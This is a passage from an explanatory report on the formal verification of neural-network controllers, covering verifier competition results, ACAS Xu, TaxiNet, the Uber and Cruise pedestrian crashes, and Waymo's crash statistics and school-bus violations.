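Results for larger networks are uneven. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar settings). The properties concern whether altering anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 can change the label. The same tool proved 123 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a ReLU network,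 and each kind needs its own bounds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the instances that a basic method could prove, but it still shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but there is reason to doubt them. The benchmark's designers had also removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal when a verifier is wrong. On other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers.

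Results are less encouraging on two benchmarks closer to robotics. In one, tools must prove that limited changes to the pixels cannot alter the answer of a network that recognises traffic signs. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. In the other, tools must prove that a network still recognises an object when a camera in a room moves slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 instances, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera when the robot drives over a door sill.

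The 2026 organisers also changed how they treat rounding. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now run every counterexample on a fixed version of reference software and require its input to lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so borderline verdicts still depend on numerical details. Such a verdict may therefore not hold on a drone whose processor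 rounds differently from the laboratory's.

Second place went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it and one from α,β-CROWN. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. Verifiers therefore need checking too. The organisers include some problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles turned into networks by the method Katz and colleagues describe. On other problems, a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

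### The same networks in flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single query to one network. A real encounter involves dozens of queries, and the advice from each one affects the input to the next. A network can give defensible advice every second and still bring the aircraft dangerously close together, for example by starting a turn too late or by turning towards the side on which the intruder is about to pass.

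*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined this closed loop and found that the prototype is unsafe. The method, quantised state backreachability, works backwards from collisions. It divides all possible situations into small cells and determines which cells could lead to a collision one step later, which could lead to those cells, and so on. If the chain never reaches a situation in which an encounter could begin, the system is safe. If it does, the path to a collision may exist only because situations were rounded into cells, so it has to be replayed with the actual networks.

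One encounter that they list step by step shows how this can happen. Sixty seconds in, the intruder is 4,208 feet away, almost exactly behind the drone and on nearly the same heading. It is catching up at about 220 feet per second, and the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation in 16 seconds. For nine seconds the networks advise a weak right turn, while the intruder drifts to the drone's right, the side the drone is turning towards. The networks then switch to a strong right turn, and the gap closes faster, at 274 feet per second. With five seconds of vertical separation left, the intruder is 1,787 feet away. At that rate it would be about 420 feet away when the separation runs out.

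Each second, the relative heading changes by exactly the drone's own turn, so the intruder is flying straight and the drone is obeying each advisory at once. Neither bad sensors nor an aggressive pilot caused the encounter. Real aircraft respond more slowly, and real sensors are less exact.

None of the ten properties applies here. Properties 1 to 4 cover every network involved, but only for intruders directly ahead or more than ten miles away. The other six concern different networks or different directions. Somebody could add an eleventh property for intruders that approach from behind, but they would first have to think of it and know the right advice for each moment. The requirement people care about is that the aircraft do not collide. It takes one line to write, but proving it requires modeling the motion of both aircraft over the whole encounter.

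### A runway has no formula

Even so, ACAS Xu is a favourable case, because its inputs are quantities with units. An engineer can write "distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet" and a verifier can cover that whole range. A camera's output is only pixels, and a runway is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. Local robustness avoids the need for a definition by starting from one recorded picture and allowing small changes to each pixel. The proof therefore covers only near-copies of that picture, not the same runway an hour later, when the shadows have moved.

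Researchers have studied this problem on TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. They have tried two substitutes for the missing formula.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues (not Guy Katz of Reluplex) used a generative model, a second neural network trained to draw the view from the aircraft. According to Ladner and colleagues, the generator takes four numbers. Two are the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. The generator turns these four numbers into an image, and the controller turns the image into a steering command. Joined end to end, the two networks form a single network with four inputs and the image as an intermediate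 layer. A verifier can then check every position and heading within a range, as it does for ACAS Xu.

The 2026 competition includes a benchmark built from this combined network. Its properties require the steering command to stay within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. This is useful because engineers can analyse the aircraft's motion much more easily with the formula than with the network. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, confirming 59 and refuting one.

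The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce. It extends to the real taxiway only if the generator can closely approximate whatever the camera will see there. Two numbers have to represent all the variation in light, weather, tyre marks and parked vehicles, and a generator trained without images of a wet taxiway will probably not produce one. No verifier can check whether the generator covers what the camera will see, because that would require the description of real images that the generator replaces. People can only test this by comparing generated images with real ones.

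A faulty generator can also cause false alarms. In a similar benchmark in the competition, this one about driving, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network has to estimate that distance from the picture. The two best tools proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples to 12. The verifier cannot distinguish counterexamples in which the second network misjudged a good picture from those in which the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

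Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues instead replaced perception with a statistical abstraction, which leaves images out of the proof. Engineers run the vision network on labelled pictures and count its errors, such as reporting "left of centre" when the aircraft is in the centre. They put these error rates into a model of the moving aircraft in place of the camera and the network. A probabilistic model checker then computes the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The size of the vision network does not make this calculation harder, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

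The result is a probability that depends on two assumptions, one that the labelled pictures resemble those the aircraft will meet, and the other about how likely one error is to follow another. Suppose the vision network misreads 5 per cent of images, and three misreadings in a row put the aircraft on the grass. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive readings are all wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But consecutive video frames look almost alike, and a shadow that causes one misreading will probably cause another. If each error makes the next one 50 per cent likely, the chance is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80. The model checker computes either figure correctly from the assumption it is given, and only recordings of real taxiing can establish which figure is closer to the truth.

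### Which robot controllers the tools can handle

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field for robots in general. It reports that formal methods have worked for controllers without learned parts, such as those based on planning algorithms, optimisation or classical control theory, and that the guarantees can cover long stretches of behaviour as well as the next action. Deep networks have made this kind of analysis much harder. Learned controllers are difficult to interpret, often do badly in situations unlike their training, and are vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs. According to the survey, the complexity that makes these controllers capable also appears to limit how much confidence people can have in them.

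For some learned controllers, tools can check the closed loop that the ten ACAS Xu properties left out. One competition benchmark covers common control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the machine's whole state. Each network comes with a safety certificate, a function that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the controller never takes the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a machine that starts in the set stays safe as long as the model of its motion is right. Three tools settled all 12 instances, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

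Another benchmark concerns a small flying robot with four rotors. The tools must show that the controller brings the robot back to a steady state after a disturbance. The two leading tools settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the network has only 275 parameters, and the benchmark replaces the real equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore hold for the imitation, and somebody still has to measure how far the real robot's motion departs from it.

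These controllers have few inputs, known equations of motion and a requirement that refers directly to measured quantities. By contrast, in a temporal-logic example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must keep visiting two offices and never enter the conference room while it is busy. Checking this requirement takes a rule that determines, for every state, whether the room is busy. In a grid-world simulation, the programmer supplies that rule. A robot with a camera has to infer whether the room is busy from images, usually with another network, and the proof is then only as reliable as that network's answers.

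Proofs can therefore cover camera-guided controllers only in part, either by considering small changes to recorded images or by using a substitute for the camera, such as an image generator. Vision-language-action models, which take both images and instructions, are even harder to verify because they are thousands of times larger than the transformers for which the best tools still leave many verification problems unsolved. For systems too complex for proofs, the survey describes falsification, a directed search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification finds real faults and can be applied to any network that developers can run, but like any test, it cannot show that no faults remain.

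## Two self-driving car crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In March 2018 a self-driving test car that Uber was developing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Both cars recorded what they detected and how they responded, often to a fraction of a second, so investigators could trace the cars' movements to particular rules in the software. Several of those rules worked as their designers intended and would have passed a check of the code against its specification.

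### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March the car was driving itself along a dry, lit road at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman walked across from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

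The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
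| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when she was still about 350 feet away, which left ample room to stop, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and a "goal" typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. The woman was crossing the road the whole time,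 but the software reclassified her too often to accumulate the positions that would have shown this.

The software never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it never gave pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

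### The one-second wait

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than the software normally allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it confirmed the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

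If the danger remained after that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The stopping distance formula v²/2a, used earlier for the robot waiter, gives a rough estimate of whether the car could still have stopped. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 26.6 metres, too far to stop in time. Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have taken 20.7 metres. But brakes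 take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, though at a much lower speed.

Removing the wait alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and by the same rough arithmetic the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Most of the chance to save her was lost during the four seconds in which the software kept reclassifying her.

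### A requirement that only the operators received

If Uber's written specification matched the design the NTSB describes, verification would have found nothing wrong with any of this behavior, even the discarding of the pedestrian's earlier positions. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip.

Uber had many opportunities to notice that its software requirements did not cover jaywalkers. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company had also trained its operators for this, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

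A broader requirement might have exposed the fault, such as "the car never hits an object it is tracking", which needs no list of object types or crossing places. Given this requirement and a model in which labels can change at any moment, a model checker would search for a sequence of labels that ends in a collision. It could easily find one that switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object". But the engineers would have to include changing labels in the model. If they assumed that every object keeps its label, they could get a valid proof that left out what went wrong in Tempe.

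Scenario testing could also have worked. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, moved a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track in front of a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

The standard car did this with Volvo's own emergency braking, which acts like a runtime monitor. Uber's test cars also had it, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest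 speed at which the pedestrian braking was designed to work. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, which solved both problems.

Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, treat jaywalking as a possible goal and start emergency braking without waiting. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows the fault was fixable, but it is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the developers already had every detail of this one. Uber reported that removing the wait had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this is limited evidence about false alarms at the higher speeds, where they had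 worried the company.

### The operator as a safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

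The safety operator's conduct was inexcusable, but relying on a person to monitor the car would have been a weak safeguard even with someone more conscientious. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable, an effect known as automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car in control. Earlier that evening she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road without incident. The software did not alert her when it began its one-second wait, even though the wait was meant partly to give her time to act.

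Uber had evidence that this safeguard was failing. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators. Supervisors seldom checked the videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained the rest. In autumn 2017 it also removed the second employee from each car, after a tablet made it easier to record events. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two.

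A supervisor can compensate for unverified software only if someone has established how often supervisors notice a failure and how quickly they act. Uber's operators had to pass a written test and a driving test, but passing a test while an examiner watches is little evidence of how attentive an operator will be during the seventy-third uneventful lap.

### San Francisco: a collision that was hard to avoid

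Cruise's car had no operator on board. Cruise commissioned an analysis of the crash from the engineering consultancy Exponent and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis is blacked out. Exponent's account of the events is still credible because it rests on video and sensor logs and some of it is damaging to Cruise. Outsiders are less able to judge the software's rules because many of the passages about them are blacked out.

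At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal and paused in the lane to the left of the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her.

According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking at the moment she landed to avoid touching her. The software lost track of her as she tumbled and sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver would probably have hit her as well. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two collisions.

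The Cruise car did miss one chance to brake earlier. Its software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian, and checked whether either would cross the car's path. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. In the seconds after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Earlier braking could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

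### A fallback action that did the harm

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

The software's response to a collision depended partly on what the car had hit and partly on which side of the car had been struck. It estimated the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software instead selected an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

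The car was already in the outermost lane, so even then it should have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. During the manoeuvre, the software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify or track them, although they were in view of a left-side camera throughout. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, which triggered a response meant for system malfunctions.

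Pulling over is a fallback action, and like the braking routine it has a precondition:

{ nobody is under the car or touching it } pull over { the car is at the roadside and has hurt nobody on the way }

Engineers could prove that the pull-over routine meets this specification, but the proof would not have helped the woman. The precondition is least likely to hold just after the car has hit someone, which is one of the times Cruise's software used the routine.

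Cruise had a sensible reason for programming its cars to pull over. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and after a sensor failure on a busy road, moving to the edge is usually safer. A rule to stop whenever something goes wrong would therefore create a new hazard. A narrower rule would have sufficed here. After contact with anything that may be a person, the car should stay still until somebody has looked. The software could have applied this rule despite its uncertainty about how to classify the woman, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing a collision response. The rule would occasionally leave a car stranded in traffic after hitting a cone. Exponent compared the car with an attentive human driver, who would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

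Cruise could have found the weakness through fault injection, in which engineers deliberately feed a system wrong data, even though it could not reasonably have been expected to test for a second car throwing a pedestrian under its own. Engineers could have given the collision software a false point of impact and observed what the car did next with a dummy in front of it. The mislabelled lane edge was a simpler problem, an error in the data that Cruise might have found by comparing the data with the car's own recordings of the street.

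Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who monitored accidents as they were reported, were watching this car too. According to notes by a Cruise employee who interviewed them, one could see and hear "the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account, because one of the two staff members declined an interview and the other did not reply. If the notes are accurate, a remote supervisor had about seven seconds to understand what was happening and stop the car, but no one stopped it.

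### Bad management or missing methods?

On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation, and a safety recall followed. The Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information, and in January 2024 the company offered a settlement. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive had resigned and that the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees. Uber had also lost permission to test in Arizona, eight days after the Tempe crash.

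There is a strong case for blaming the Tempe crash on poor management at Uber. The NTSB attributed the company's poor risk assessment and lax supervision to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Within nine months, Uber had corrected the main faults using techniques that already existed.

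In San Francisco, poor management explains the aftermath better than the crash itself. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude for what Cruise told its regulators. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company's briefings on 3 October. In the meetings with the Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal agency, Cruise's representatives relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves. A poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the video properly. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive, though it worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. It also did not review the safety of the cars, so its findings explain why Cruise lost its permit but do not show whether better managers would have prevented the pull-over.

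Better managers would probably have kept Volvo's braking switched on, tested for jaywalkers and watched the operators. But somebody has to think of each requirement before it can be checked, and a company cannot tell when its list of requirements is complete. Regulators could not supply a complete list either. In 2019 the United States had no federal safety standard for automated driving systems, and the NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of how well these systems perceive their surroundings would be difficult to develop. Safety reports to the federal agency were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California.

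In both cars, the problem began with uncertain perception, and rules that engineers had chosen in advance made it worse. Ordinary driving had not exposed those rules. Cruise counted the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. Investigators did not attribute either crash to software that learned or changed while driving, which is Tikhanychev's main concern.

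## Waymo's fleet: evidence from miles driven

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers crash statistics rather than a proof that its cars are safe. It compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. A crash counts even if, as in Tempe, no engineer had written a requirement that covered it. The data also come from real streets and pedestrians rather than a model of them.

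By mid-2026, the evidence from miles driven strongly favoured Waymo. But in the autumn of 2025, when the figures were already good, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The company traced many of these violations to a software update.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has a small probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, either its rate is below r or it has been lucky. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the probability of that much luck must be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives the distance:

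e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at rate r. The same formula gives the three million accident-free hours in Leahy and colleagues' example.

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the first nine months of 2025, according to a government estimate in School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than average, and 545 million to show that it is half as deadly. The first figure rises to 431 million miles if there is one death and 572 million if there are two. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this kind of calculation for self-driving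 cars in 2016.

A large fleet can drive that far, but the same arithmetic makes it infeasible to test for the reliability that people expect of aircraft. If an airliner's software may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flying hours, testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to do that. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also rejected the popular remedy of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. This helps only as far as the versions fail independently, and nobody can establish that at such low failure rates without the same infeasible amount of testing.

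A robotaxi fleet does not quite meet any of the formula's three assumptions: that every mile carries the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the car stays the same throughout.

### What Waymo has recorded

Waymo reports on its safety dashboard that, by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the dashboard's figures for the percentage reduction in each type of crash and the number of crashes avoided.

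| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on charts. The ranges in the table are approximations that use the Poisson distribution, as Waymo does, and treat the human rate as exact. Even at the unfavourable end of the first range, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the estimated human rate were more than six times too high.

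The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

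Waymo did these calculations itself. Its researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, with results for up to 56.7 million miles, and the dashboard applies the same method to the longer record. The mileage is Waymo's own figure, but the crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

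Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance the formula requires, but the company concedes that this is not enough to compare fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The national death rate would be a poor benchmark anyway, because it includes freeways and country roads. In Atlanta the dashboard shows a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there, and by the formula they would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and that difference is not statistically significant either.

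A count of three is also sensitive to missing data. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and lists it as "unknown" until then. If two of these unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 91 per cent, which would still be excellent.

### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that this is the driving its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, which also used a tougher benchmark of human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries than this group.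 The comparison accounts for the advantage of newer cars, but some of the human drivers in it will still have been drunk.

Waymo assesses individual crashes by comparing its car with a model of an attentive driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. According to Waymo's statement, quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, whereas an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. This comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school when children were around, and NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in such places.

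Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, so they have fewer people on board to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the empty trips do not explain the fall in injury crashes.

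Some critics say that crashes are the wrong thing to count, and their objection is harder to answer. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's software is supposed to treat a dead light as an all-way stop, but many cars froze, which is their fallback when they cannot interpret a situation. There were too few remote staff to help them all. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports from city records that Waymo cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. About 60 of them had to be removed by hand, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told the magazine that such a blockage takes about 20 minutes to clear on average.

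Waymo replies that its record includes any collision with one of its stopped cars, but the record does not include delays the cars cause to ambulances. The power cut also violated the formula's assumption that failures are independent, because every car ran the same software and needed the same remote staff at the same moment.

### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop sign (the "stop arm"), and stay stopped until the bus driver turns the signals off. On an undivided road, this applies to traffic in both directions. This requirement is far easier for engineers to write than "do not crash into people".

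Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a similar incident in Atlanta. It inferred that there had probably been earlier cases, because the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

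Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers file when they recall a product. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this dangerous behaviour until engineers changed the predictions it relied on.

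Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and distributed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall of all 3,067 affected vehicles on 10 December, after they had received the new software. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September, and reported no collisions. But Austin alone had counted 19 violations, starting almost a month before the new release was in general use, so at least seven probably had another cause.

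After the fix, Waymo said that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), but the violations continued. On 1 December the company received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to Community Impact (2025). The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and repeated the request on 4 December, but the company refused. The two did hold a four-hour joint trial with two Waymo cars and seven district buses of different makes. According to a district official quoted in School Transportation News, "another two or three violations" followed. By late January 2026 the total in Austin had reached about two dozen, at least four of them after the update.

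One of these, unlike the others, followed a human error. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Referring the question to a person was sensible, but an agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, gives this account but does not yet determine the probable cause.

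Five human drivers passed the same bus. In a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the district had once recorded more than 10,000 such violations a year by human drivers, and that he was confident Waymo's cars did better. They may well do, but a comparison would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Pickford, of the school district's police, said in The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers seldom reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Unlike a ticket, which corrects one driver, a software fix can correct three thousand cars in a fortnight, but an incomplete fix leaves the fault in all of them.

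On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. But in Austin's own count up to January, most came before that, so the agency must be including later or other cases, or using different criteria.

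Waymo told the same newspaper that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In January Peña said the fleet encountered school buses "thousands" of times a week. If that means 2,000, and schools were open for about 20 weeks between April and early November, the fleet had about 40,000 encounters without a citation. By the formula, the rate of cited violations is then below about 1 in 13,000 encounters. The true rate of violations could be higher, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer at the scene.

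### A good average with a bad fault inside it

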